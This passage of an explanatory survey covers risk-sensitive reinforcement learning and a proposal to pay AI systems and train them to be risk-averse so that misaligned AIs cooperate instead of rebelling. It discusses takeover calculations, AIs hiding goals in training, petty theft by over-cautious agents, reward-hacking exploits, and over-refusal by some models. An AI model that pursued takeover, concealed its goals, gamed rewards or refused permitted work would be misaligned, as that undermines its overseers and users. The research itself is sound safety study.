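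The method works well when the designer knows what can go wrong and how often it does. Greenberg and colleagues' sampler can find which conditions are hardest for the current policy, but it only searches among conditions the designer has made adjustable. If the loss depends on something else, such as an unusual sequence of the agent's own actions, simulating more sensor failures won't reveal it.

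Stress scenarios need less information. The designer runs the policy through a listed disaster and requires a tolerable result however improbable the disaster is, so there is no need to estimate a tiny probability. But if the optimiser trains against the list, passing becomes another target, and a policy can do well on the listed disasters while still failing in others. Scenarios held back from training are a better check, at least until designers have used them to choose among many policies.

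### Pessimistic bounds on the estimate

Another remedy is to apply the pessimism of the previous section to the risk estimate itself and choose the policy with the highest lower bound on its CVaR. After 100 clean runs, the designer can be 95% confident only that the chance of the loss is below about 3%. At that limit, losses would make up about 59% of the worst twentieth of episodes, so the lower bound on CVaR at α = 0.05 is about −590, and the dangerous policy no longer looks safe.

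However, the safe policy gets almost the same bound. The designers have seen it return 0.5 in each of 100 episodes, which doesn't rule out a rare loss of 1,000 either. Its bound is slightly lower because 0.5 is less than 1, so the designers still choose the dangerous policy. The method helps when the safe policy has a longer record. After 10,000 episodes without a loss, its bound rises to about −5.5, far above the dangerous policy's, and the designers choose it. Pessimism about the estimate favours well-tested policies, which are not always the safest.

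*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) develops this approach for choosing a policy from records of past decisions, each containing a situation, the action taken and the resulting reward. Wan, Li and Wu estimate the whole distribution of rewards that a new policy would earn, giving more weight to actions that the old policy rarely took. If the old policy never took the new policy's action in some situation, the records contain no evidence about that action there, so they assume the worst possible outcome. They point out that assuming the best possible outcome would bias the method towards untried policies.

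An error in the estimated distribution limits the error in the risk score:

error in score ≤ L × largest error in the estimated distribution.

For CVaR with rewards between 0 and D, L is D/α. At α = 0.05, misjudging the distribution by one percentage point can shift the CVaR by up to a fifth of the reward range. Halving α doubles the possible shift, so the guarantee weakens as designers focus on rarer disasters.

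Wan and colleagues also make the bounds hold for all candidate policies at once. This addresses the strongest part of the sceptical argument, because the chosen policy's true score is then probably above its bound however many candidates the optimiser compared. This requires looser bounds. If one of 1,000 candidates has no losses in 100 runs, a simple version of the correction can only rule out a loss probability above about 9% for it, so the policies that lost 1,000 in 5% of episodes would no longer pass as safe.

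Their main theorem is that the chosen policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. The records have to cover the best policy's actions but not those of every candidate. No method can improve on this rate, which is the same as the rate for maximising the mean. This contradicts any version of the sceptical view which holds that searching harder always corrupts an estimated risk score.

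Much of the sceptics' argument survives, though, because the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. It covers single decisions, whereas most reinforcement learning policies make long sequences of them. The designer must know how likely the old policy was to take each action and what range of rewards is possible. If the designer believes the worst loss is 10 when it is really 1,000, the bound offers no protection. The records must also come from the same environment in which the new policy will act. The institutions that sold together in 1998 did not meet this condition, because their own selling changed the market.

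## The case for making AI systems risk-averse about resources

The arguments so far concern the score an agent maximises in training, but risk aversion could also matter in a trained AI system's own preferences. In Forethought's report of June 2026, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose that developers train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, which doesn't require changing the training reward.

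Thornley and MacAskill consider the possibility that training goes wrong and gives an AI a goal nobody intended, such as making as many paperclips as it can. If the AI pursued that goal openly, its developers would modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to escape their control. Thornley and MacAskill propose that developers pay the AI for its work and, after some vetting, let it spend the money on whatever it likes, including paperclips. An AI that rebelled and failed would lose this income.

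### A 51% chance of $394

Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success brings resources worth W dollars, where W is astronomically large, and failure brings nothing. Humans promise the AI x dollars if it cooperates, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep the promise. A risk-neutral AI cooperates if 0.51x is more than 0.5W, so the humans would have to offer it about 98% of W. Nobody could credibly offer that much, and few people would want to.

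Now give the AI constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) over its wealth w in dollars, with β = 0.01:

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w).

An agent like this maximises the entropic risk of its own wealth. A successful rebellion has a utility of almost exactly 1, the highest possible, so the expected utility of rebelling is about 0.5. The expected utility of cooperating is 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 when x is above 100 × log 51, or about 393.2. An offer of $394 is therefore enough to make the agent prefer cooperating, whether W is the wealth of a galaxy or of the whole universe.

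More generally, if the AI expects payment with probability p and a successful rebellion with probability q, it cooperates when

x > (1/β) log(p / (p − q)).

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Offer needed, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $12 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 60% | 50% | $179 |
| 51% | 50% | $393 |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 |
| 50% | 50% or more | no offer is enough |

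The payment needed to keep a risk-averse AI cooperative depends mostly on how much it trusts humans to pay. A small payment is enough until the AI's chance of being paid falls almost to its chance of seizing control, and then no payment is enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI nearly certain of winning can't be bought. They expect earlier, weaker AIs to be less sure of success, and hope to pay them to reveal any misaligned goals and help with safety research before stronger ones arrive. They also consider whether a risk-averse AI might seize control to prevent a catastrophe or make the future more predictable, and argue that payment usually outweighs these motives.

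If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, $394 today is worth as much to it as a wage of about 10 cents a day. For a language model that writes 100 tokens (fragments of words) per second, that wage comes to about 1.2 cents per million tokens, roughly 0.1% of what leading developers charge customers. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more, perhaps a thousand times as much, in case developers misjudge the AI's trust in them or its attitude to risk. They would also pay every running copy of a model, because one copy may not care whether another gets paid.

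### Why this kind of risk aversion

Many utility curves flatten as wealth grows, but with some of them the humans would still have to offer an enormous amount. If an AI has logarithmic utility and $1, and W is 10^60 dollars, then with the same probabilities as before the humans would have to offer it about 10^58.8 dollars, or one-fifteenth of W. A logarithm has no upper limit, so a large enough prize can always outweigh the offer. CARA utility never exceeds 1, which is why the calculation there doesn't depend on the size of W.

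A CARA agent doesn't take more risk as it gets richer, so it wouldn't become more willing to rebel as its savings grew. An agent with logarithmic utility would accept larger gambles as it got richer. Uncertain income from unrelated sources doesn't affect a CARA agent's choices either. This makes training easier, because developers can tell which choice is right without knowing how much money the AI thinks it has or whether it counts its other copies' income as its own. Thornley and MacAskill point out that only CARA and risk-neutral agents make choices that don't depend on their wealth or unrelated income.

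Proponents of risk-averse AI also want a preference that the AI won't abandon on reflection. Someone who refuses one favourable bet may accept a hundred of them, because wins and losses tend to even out. A risk-averse AI that reasoned this way about its many future choices, or those of its many copies, might start to act as if it were risk-neutral.

Steady and Risky, the two policies from earlier, show that risk measures differ in whether repeating a choice changes the agent's preference. An agent maximising CVaR with α = 0.1 prefers Steady for a single round, by 50 to 0. If it must commit to one policy for 100 independent rounds and judges the total, it prefers Risky, which scores about 8,450 to Steady's 5,000. For an entropic agent with β = 0.05, the scores of independent rounds add up. Risky scores 44.9 for one round and 4,490 for 100, so the agent prefers Steady in both cases. CARA agents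 also satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so no series of trades that they would accept can leave them worse off for certain.

Thornley and MacAskill accept that it is unwise by human standards to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. But they see nothing in this preference that would lead a reflective AI to give it up.

### Too much caution leads to theft

A larger β makes rebellion even less attractive, but it can make petty crime more attractive. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it, or cooperate for what it thinks is a 51% chance of being paid $394. At β = 0.01, theft is worth 0.094 and cooperation 0.500, so the AI cooperates. At β = 1, $10 already gives the AI close to its maximum utility, so theft is worth 0.99 and cooperation 0.51, and the AI steals. The switch comes at a β of about 0.072. Above that, raising the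 wage doesn't help, because even an infinite wage would be worth only 0.51. To prevent the theft, the developers would have to become more trustworthy or make stealing harder.

β can also be far below 0.01. With β = 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about small sums and values a 50% chance of $2,001 at about $1,000. Preventing the rebellion in the first example would then take about $3.9 million, or around $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill think this could still be worth paying if the AI is very capable. Developers can therefore aim for a β anywhere in a range of at least four orders of magnitude, which matters because they can't set an AI's preferences precisely.

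### A wage that agrees with the training reward

Thornley and MacAskill think that developers need to use real payments to teach an AI such preferences. An AI trained to be cautious about points in a game might also care about paperclips, and still be willing to gamble everything for more of them. Money and computing power, by contrast, can be used to get almost anything an AI might want. They conjecture that if an AI becomes risk-averse about these resources, its attitude to its final goals will have to change too, because otherwise it would be acting against those goals or be badly mistaken about what money can buy.

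The simplest way to train an AI to be risk-averse is to offer it lotteries, such as a choice between $4 for sure and a coin toss for $10, and reward the choice that an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would make. But this takes time away from the rest of training, and developers have to know what probabilities the AI assigns to the outcomes. A second method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, avoids both problems. Developers leave the ordinary training reward unchanged and pay the AI according to that reward, showing the AI each payment as it arrives. They choose the payments so that the AI's expected utility from money rises and falls exactly with its expected return.

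Let r_t be the reward at step t, γ the usual discount factor, and A_t the AI's wealth after that step. Each reward should raise the AI's utility by a fixed multiple k of its discounted value:

u(A_t) − u(A_{t−1}) = kγ^(t−1) r_t.

When these differences are added up over an episode, all the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

u(A_T) = u(A_0) + k × return.

Averaging both sides shows that a policy with a higher expected return always has a higher expected utility. To find the payment P_t, let η be the factor by which the AI should discount payments at each step, so that A_t = A_{t−1} + η^(t−1) P_t. Substituting the CARA utility function gives

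exp(−βA_{t−1}) × (1 − exp(−βη^(t−1) P_t)) = kγ^(t−1) r_t,

and solving for the payment gives

P_t = −(1/(βη^(t−1))) log(1 − kγ^(t−1) r_t exp(βA_{t−1})).

The example below has β = 0.01, k = 0.1, no discounting and no initial wealth. The AI earns one unit of reward at a time.

| Total reward | Utility | Latest payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $10.54 | $10.54 |
| 2 | 0.2 | $11.78 | $22.31 |
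| 5 | 0.5 | $18.23 | $69.31 |
| 8 | 0.8 | $40.55 | $160.94 |
| 9 | 0.9 | $69.31 | $230.26 |

The payments grow just fast enough to offset the declining utility the AI gets from each extra dollar. A tenth unit would need an infinite payment, because no finite sum gives a utility of 1. Developers therefore have to limit the rewards and the AI's wealth, and make k small enough. If a reward is negative, the AI pays a fine.

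Training with this schedule discourages an AI from being risk-neutral about money. For example, one policy might always earn five units of reward, while another earns one or eight with equal probability. The second policy has a lower average reward, 4.5, but higher average pay, about $86 compared with $69. An AI that wanted to maximise its average pay would choose the second policy and lose training reward, so training would push it away from that preference.

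The method has no effect if the return can take only two values, as when a model either solves a problem or doesn't. Every AI that prefers more money to less then maximises the chance of the higher payment, whatever its attitude to risk. Thornley and MacAskill reply that most training setups also penalise long answers or give partial credit, and that developers could let the AI bet on its own success.

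A harder problem is that an AI that cares only about its training reward, and ignores the money, behaves in training exactly like the CARA agent the method is meant to produce. The method also doesn't protect the reward from Goodhart's law. The payments lead a risk-averse AI to maximise the mean of the proxy reward, as an ordinary agent would, and an exploit that raises the proxy reward raises the AI's pay. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that developers may reward cheating by accident. They argue that an AI could learn to cheat on its tasks and still be risk-averse about resources, though they want experiments to check this.

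### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Developers can afford to offer real lotteries over a few dollars, but they can't safely offer a chance to take over the world. The proposal therefore works only if caution learned on small gambles carries over to vast ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD to measure whether it does. Thornley is a co-author.

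The language models trained only on gambles with prizes of up to $100, and the target was constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with β = 0.01. The hardest test used prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each test question included a "Cooperate" option, with a good chance of a modest payment, and a "Rebel" option, with a lower chance of an immense one. The prompts included an instruction to treat the largest dollar figures as representing real resources, because models tended to respond that such sums are far larger than the world economy.

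| Training of Qwen3-8B | "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | about 2% |
| Activation steering | about 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation | about 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked examples of the right choice. In tie training, some of those examples have two or three equally good options. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of better and worse answers. Activation steering shifts the model's internal activity as it answers, without changing its weights.

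Caution learned on small gambles carries over, but unreliably. The best models still chose to rebel about a third of the time. If each choice were independent, a model that cooperates 70% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of getting through ten opportunities without rebelling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet a reliable failsafe. They found similar effects in four other small models, and the training did not significantly reduce scores on a test of general knowledge.

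In a separate experiment, they trained a reward model to score reasoning about such gambles. It scored risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of comparisons. This suggests that the right choices are easy to recognise and reward, as Thornley and MacAskill claim, but it is weaker evidence about what a model trained with that reward would choose.

These models also had no known plan to rebel and no real money at stake. An AI with secret ambitions might give cautious answers in training and gamble once it had a real opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill think this is less of a danger for risk aversion than for most alignment targets, because a model might learn risk aversion before it understands its situation well enough to deceive anyone. In one experiment they cite, training GPT-4o on only 32 examples made it choose cautiously and describe itself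 as cautious. They also point out that the AI doesn't need the right goals, since even a paperclip maximiser would be safe enough if it were sufficiently risk-averse. These are reasons to expect the training to be easier, but nobody has tried it on a model that is actively resisting.

### Training a cautious character

Another approach is to describe the kind of agent the model should be and let it infer how such an agent would behave. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. Thornley co-wrote this paper too.

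Dhoot and colleagues wrote 12 versions of a "constitution", a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements about attitudes to risk and resources. Every version included the CARA formula with β = 0.01, but they differed in style, the number of worked examples, and whether they listed values of the utility curve. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, had the constitution in its prompt, while the student, the model being trained, did not. The student answered 960 open-ended questions on subjects from personal finance to computing budgets, and training then moved its answers towards what the teacher would have written. They left out questions with two options and stated probabilities, so the student was never trained on the benchmark's format.

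The students still did about as well on RiskAverseOOD's main tests as models trained directly on its format. On the two Qwen models, they had a clearer advantage when the format changed, for example when the model had to act through a software tool or when words such as "likely" replaced numerical probabilities. The best students made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on the two models, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the benchmark's own format. Each of these students was the best of 12, so their scores are probably a little inflated. On the Gemma models, training on the benchmark's format worked as well or better.

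The benchmark-trained models seem to have learned the format of their training examples partly at the expense of the risk-averse preference. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the menu of options and let the models divide a budget freely, they often answered in the style of those examples and put the whole budget on the gamble. Character training made one model, the student based on the larger Gemma model, too cautious. It turned down favourable gambles in every question set close to the point of indifference. An AI that cautious might choose a small theft that was almost certain to succeed over earning an honest wage.

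The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution. On all four models, statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than rules about what to do in a given situation. Extra worked examples usually made the results worse.

As a side effect, the training also increased all four models' preference for myopic reward, meaning a smaller reward now over a larger one later. This matters because Thornley and MacAskill want to pay for some work years afterwards, once humans can judge it. To match $394 today, a payment in five years has to be about $633 at a discount rate of 10% a year, and nearly $3,000 at 50%. That is still cheap, but an AI that gave almost no weight to later years would not work for a deferred bonus of any size. But such an AI would also be less interested in a takeover whose benefits were years away.

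### Objections and replies

Online critics of the proposal worried that it conflicts with giving an AI good goals of its own. An AI that wanted to solve a hard safety problem, or to help countries agree to slow down AI development, would sometimes have to take risks to get the resources it needed. A company run largely by cautious AIs might avoid risks that its owners want it to take. And if an AI works only for its wage, the quality of its work is limited by how well developers can measure it.

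Thornley and MacAskill answer that the AI would be risk-averse only about its own resources. They compare it to a hedge fund trader who is usually cautious with personal savings but whose bonus encourages bolder trades with the fund's money. The payment schedule shown earlier works the same way if each unit of reward is a unit of the fund's profit. An AI with β = 0.01 would prefer a coin toss between two and nine units of profit to a sure five, because the coin toss has the higher average. Paying it a dollar for every dollar of profit would make it as cautious with the fund's money as with its own.

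Thornley has also stressed that risk aversion is meant as a failsafe and that training should still aim mainly for good goals. In some of the lotteries, developers could instruct the AI to choose the cautious option. An obedient AI would choose it because of the instruction and would have no reason to change its goals, while a disobedient one would still learn caution. Nobody has yet shown that training separates the two cases this cleanly. The report advises against combining CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising human welfare, because such an AI might refuse a very beneficial instruction to avoid a tiny risk of disaster.

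It is harder to design payments for work that humans can't easily check. One critic imagined an AI that advises humans on how to control its successor and earns money only if they accept its plan. That AI would do best to write a plan that sounds convincing. Thornley replied that the developers should pay a basic wage whether or not they accept the plan, as long as the AI follows instructions and they don't catch it doing anything suspicious. They would add a bonus years later if the plan turned out well. The AI would then want humans to survive and approve of its work. But for the bonus to motivate it, the AI has to believe that humans will still be able to judge the plan and will keep their promise after society has changed beyond recognition.

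Another objection is that a risk-averse AI gives no warning. A risk-neutral AI might rebel early, when it was likely to fail, and the failed attempt would alert the world. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether risk aversion would just delay rebellion until nobody could stop it. MacAskill replied that an AI could be paid to produce convincing evidence of misalignment, which would provide a similar warning without the damage.

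One critic doubted that people would find such evidence as alarming as a failed takeover, and suggested that developers might just retrain any model that accepted a deal until it stopped doing so. That could select for models that hide their goals better. Thornley suggested a test that anyone with access to a misaligned, risk-averse AI could repeat: give it money, tell it to donate it all to a particular charity, and watch it spend the money on something else. He also pointed out that early rebellions are useful as warnings only if people are willing to risk one succeeding. The critic still thought a failed takeover would be stronger evidence, but on balance preferred risk-averse AIs to risk-neutral ones, perhaps with a few risk-neutral ones kept for experiments.

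Thornley and MacAskill argue that an outsider can't lure a risk-averse AI away from its developers by offering more than their small wage if the AI trusts the outsider less. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay it $394, and at most a 50% chance that the outsider will hand over the universe, it stays with its developers. It may also suspect that the outsider's offer is a test. The argument depends on developers keeping their promises, and fake offers in safety tests could teach AIs to doubt real ones.

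### Whose attitude to risk?

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask how to match an AI's attitude to risk to that of the people it works for. A pensioner living off savings and an investor with money to spare might give an AI the same instructions but want different decisions. On this view, an AI that is too cautious for its user is misaligned, as is one that is too reckless, so no single β could be right for everyone.

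The two views are compatible in principle, because an AI could be very cautious with its own money while its pay makes it as bold or as careful with a client's money as the client wants. The experiments suggest that current models don't keep these attitudes separate. The caution that Zhang and colleagues trained into models partly carried over to decisions about money for a user and about saving lives. This is encouraging evidence about generalisation, but the trained model would serve a user who wanted the highest average return less well. In their Gemma models, Dhoot and colleagues saw a strong effect on decisions about computing time and a weaker one on decisions about money for another user, which is closer to the separation that the proposal needs.

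Matching an AI to its user also requires knowing how the AI behaves. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a November preprint that Clatterbuck co-wrote. Their basic question offered a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a currency in the game) and a sure amount between 5 and 15. They repeated each version 50 times and found the sure amount at which a model switched between the gamble and the sure option, its certainty equivalent. They then changed the wording, the order of the options and other details that shouldn't matter.

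Newer models were closer to risk-neutral. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral, presumably because a model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens, but a sure 10 over the gamble, switches at about 9.5. They think newer models give steadier answers because those models just calculate expected values. They also found that many ignored context, such as legal limits or what the payoff consisted of.

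Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context, and its answers varied more. Its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens between runs, while no other leading model tested exceeded 0.034. The paper's figures show it was the least stable of these models, although the text calls it the most stable. Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that leading models are moving towards extremes, becoming either persistently risk-neutral or so cautious that they refuse too much. Neither extreme would suit users with different attitudes to risk.

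The trend is also unwelcome for Thornley and MacAskill, although the 20-token question can't show how far models are from their target. If a token is worth a dollar, a CARA agent with β = 0.01 values the gamble at $9.50, so it would give almost the same answers as GPT-5.6. Their answers would differ at larger stakes, where the agent values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38 and a 50% chance of the universe at about $69.

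## Whether the risk lies in the outcome or in the reward

An agent can be unsure of its return because it doesn't know how the episode will turn out (outcome uncertainty) or because it doesn't know what the result is worth (reward uncertainty). Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, uses the standard terms: aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and remains however much data the agent collects, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and shrinks as data comes in. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) warns against confusing aversion to the two, because standard risk-averse agents respond only to aleatoric uncertainty. The case for pessimism about rewards concerns epistemic uncertainty. If a designer wants protection from exploits but makes the agent averse to aleatoric uncertainty, the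 result can be worse than with no risk aversion.

### An exploit that pays every time

Suppose the agent can also choose an exploit that earns a proxy reward of 80 in every episode but a true reward of 0. The proxy rewards of Steady and Risky are accurate. A risk-neutral agent picks Risky, which has a mean of 90. An agent maximising CVaR at α = 0.1 picks the exploit, because it scores Risky at 0, Steady at 50 and the exploit at 80. Risk aversion therefore lowers the average true reward from 90 to 0. A CVaR agent makes the same choice at any α below 0.5, and so does an entropic agent with β above about 0.015.

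Risk aversion over outcomes favours an exploit that works more reliably than the task itself. Doing the task as intended often involves some luck, but a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess will earn that reward every time if it closes its eyes.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures a policy's misalignment by the average size of the gap between proxy and true reward over the states and actions the policy visits. The exploit has a gap of 80, but its returns have a variance of 0. A designer therefore can't detect the gap from the spread of returns and needs other evidence that the reward might be wrong.

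### Which average comes first

Suppose the evidence comes from ten reward models that split over the exploit as they did over the suspect answer earlier. Eight give it 100 and two give it 0, so it still averages 80. The models don't differ on Steady or Risky. The agent's choice now depends on where the designer applies CVaR.

| Where CVaR applies | Steady | Risky | Exploit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
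| Nowhere (plain mean) | 50 | 90 | 80 | Risky |
| Outcomes only, α = 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 80 | Exploit |
| Reward models only, α = 0.2 | 50 | 90 | 0 | Risky |
| Both together, α = 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | Steady |

The three cautious scores are

- **outcomes only:** CVaR over outcomes of the average return across models;
- **reward models only:** CVaR over models of the average return across outcomes;
- **both together:** CVaR over all combinations of a model and an outcome.

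A risk measure responds only to the variation that remains when the designer applies it. Averaging the ten models into a single reward removes their disagreement, so the exploit looks safe. If the designer averages over outcomes instead, the variation in Risky's outcomes disappears but the models' disagreement remains. The two values of α don't explain the difference, because CVaR across the models gives the same scores at α = 0.1 as at 0.2. Entropic risk with β = 0.05 also leads to the same choices.

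Maximising the plain mean avoids the exploit here only because the exploit's average is below 90. If the eight approving models gave it 120, its average would be 96 and a risk-neutral agent would pick it. Its CVaR across the models at α = 0.2 would still be 0.

An agent averse to both kinds of uncertainty picks Steady, so it earns 40 less per episode on average than it would with Risky. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how often the system will run. Rigter notes that averaging over outcomes is natural for a policy that runs many times, because good and bad luck even out. Over 10,000 episodes, Risky would average close to 90 per episode, while the exploit would earn a true reward of 0 every time. But a good long-run average is not enough if one failure could kill a patient.

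In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) describe two ways to apply a utility curve when an agent is unsure how its environment works. The first applies it to the average return under each possible model of the environment, and the second applies it to the actual return. They describe the second as sensitive only to chance, which isn't quite right because it averages utility over models as well as outcomes. If every model predicts a definite return, the two versions are identical, and both penalise disagreement between the models. To ignore that disagreement, the designer has to average the models before applying the curve.

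They also point out that if the agent's belief converges to the true model, an agent averse only to ignorance behaves like a risk-neutral one. With enough evidence about the exploit, the ten reward models would agree, and this agent would no longer have a reason to be cautious. An agent averse to chance would stay cautious, because Risky would still fail in a tenth of episodes.

### Learning from ambiguous demonstrations

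Reward uncertainty is especially common when a robot learns from human demonstrations, since many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply CVaR to this uncertainty. Their method, BROIL, starts from a probability distribution over reward functions, which can come from demonstrations, earlier tasks or inverse reward design. It then maximises

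λ × (average of J(π, r) over r) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR_α of J(π, r) over r),

where J(π, r) is the expected return of policy π under reward function r. At λ = 1 the agent cares only about the average reward function, and at λ = 0 only about the worst fraction α of them. (Brown and colleagues write α for the confidence level, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here.)

With a finite sample of reward functions and a known environment, this is a linear program because the expected return under each reward function, J = η · r, is linear in the policy's occupancy measure η. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, and problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

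One test concerned when to replace the parts of an ageing machine. Replacing them was expensive. Doing nothing cost little on average but had a small chance of costing a great deal, and this chance grew as the machine aged. At λ = 1, the best policy never replaced the parts. At λ = 0 and α = 0.01, it sometimes replaced them in the two middle stages of ageing and always in the last. Brown and colleagues found that intermediate values of λ gave up a little average return for a large improvement in CVaR.

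The policy acts at random in the middle stages because mixing actions hedges between reward functions. Suppose one reward function gives 100 for turning left and 0 for turning right, the other does the reverse, and the two are equally likely. At α = 0.5, always turning left scores 0, and so does always turning right. Choosing by coin toss averages 50 under both reward functions, so BROIL scores it 50. CVaR taken over the reward function and the coin toss together would score it 0, because half of the combinations return 0.

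Another test used a grid with white and red squares. The demonstrator stayed on white, but the demonstration didn't show what to do in one corner, where the shortest way out crossed red squares. An agent maximising the average reward took the shortcut. The fully cautious agent also took it, through a single red square, because white squares might be penalised too and the longer route crossed more of them. The agent avoided red entirely when Brown and colleagues applied CVaR to the policy's advantage over the demonstrator, J(π, r) − J(demonstrator, r). Worst-case methods need a common reference point for the reward functions, and the demonstrator provides one. Comparing the policy with the demonstrator also makes red squares look riskier, because the demonstrator never entered one.

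### A robot that stays where it is safe

BROIL's linear program requires a small environment with known probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends BROIL to larger problems with PG-BROIL. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes, scores every episode under every candidate reward function, and gives extra weight in the next update to the reward functions under which the current policy does worst. Since the tail consists of reward functions rather than episodes, the algorithm learns from all the episodes and avoids blindness to success. It can still become unstable when λ is close to 0.

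Javed and colleagues compared PG-BROIL with RAIL, an earlier method that applies CVaR to episodes under a single learned reward. A simulated robot had to pick up rubbish in a white area without straying into the grey region around it. It learned from three pairs of demonstrations and a human's preference within each pair. The figures are averages over 100-step test episodes.

| Method | Objective | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey region |
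|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Mean over episodes, one reward | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| RAIL | CVaR over episodes, one reward | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian REX | Mean over many rewards | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL | Mean and CVaR over many rewards | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The demonstrations didn't make clear whether picking up rubbish was good or whether being in the white area was enough. The average reward function gave the two about equal weight, so a robot could earn reward by staying in the white area and doing little. Because this exploit is reliable, aversion to bad luck doesn't discourage it. But many of the candidate reward functions gave a negative weight to being in the white area. A robot that did little scored badly under those functions, so PG-BROIL had to collect rubbish to do well under all of them.

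RAIL's result doesn't isolate the effect of where CVaR is applied, because RAIL and GAIL imitate demonstrations and were given only the better one of each pair, while Bayesian REX and PG-BROIL learned from the preferences. Comparing Bayesian REX with PG-BROIL is cleaner, because both used the same distribution over rewards. The comparison still favours PG-BROIL somewhat, since Javed and colleagues report its result at the best value of λ they tried, 0.8.

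In another test, a robot arm had to reach a target without passing through a region that never appeared in the demonstrations. The average reward function happened to give that region a positive weight, and the arm trained on it spent 13.5 steps per episode there. The arm trained with PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps in the region and 102 at the target, about as many at the target as the arm trained on the average reward. RAIL also mostly kept out of the region, with 2.1 steps, but spent only 4.6 steps at the target. In the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL landed an average of 23.9 more hits than it took, while no other method had a margin above 1.7.

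Javed and colleagues say RAIL did poorly in the rubbish task because it accounts for chance instead of uncertainty about the reward. The stronger claim, that aversion to chance can push an agent towards an exploit, rests on examples like the one with Risky. RAIL collected less rubbish than GAIL, its risk-neutral counterpart, but this is only weak evidence for the stronger claim because results varied a lot between runs.

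### Caution about both at once

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR jointly to uncertainty about the environment and to chance within it. In their setting the agent knows the reward but not the environment's probabilities. They prove that the opponent behind CVaR can make both bad models of the environment and bad luck within each model more likely, as long as the product of the factors by which it changes their probabilities never exceeds 1/α. Suppose an option fails only if either of two models, out of ten equally likely ones, is right and an event with probability 0.1 also occurs. At α = 0.1, the opponent can make those two models five times as likely and the event twice as likely, which raises the chance of failure from 2% to 20%.

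One test of this used a betting game with an unknown chance of winning. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet in six rounds. Before the first bet, it estimates its chance of winning each round at 10/11, but its belief is concentrated on games that it would nearly always win or nearly always lose. After one loss, the chance of losing again is therefore about 55%, and the chance of losing the first two bets is about 5%. An agent that replaces this belief with a fixed 10/11 chance of winning puts the chance of losing the first two bets below 1%.

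At α = 0.03, the agent that applied CVaR to the fixed average of the models kept betting and ended with nothing in the worst 3% of games. The agent that considered both uncertainties together hardly bet and had a CVaR of 9.98. At α = 0.2 the difference was small, 19.3 against 20.1. The fixed average did not account for how one mistaken belief can cause a whole series of losses. An error in a reward function can likewise affect every episode in which the agent repeats the same behaviour.

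*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) uses entropic risk for both uncertainties, which makes the best policy efficient to compute. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) also applies one risk measure to both, for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, and proposes separate levels of caution as future work. In the example with the ten reward models, a designer could apply CVaR at α = 0.5 to the outcomes under each model and then at α = 0.2 across the models. Risky would score 80, Steady 50 and the exploit 0. The designer would have to choose the levels carefully, because the opponent can reweight outcomes and models separately and so multiply the probability of a bad combination by up to 10.

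### What varies when a language model answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. Each token is an action, and the next state is the text so far with that token added. Hahami and colleagues point out that these transitions are deterministic, and conclude that the relevant random variable in RLHF is the reward. A fixed reward model also gives the same answer the same score every time, so very little can go wrong by chance once the model has written its answer.

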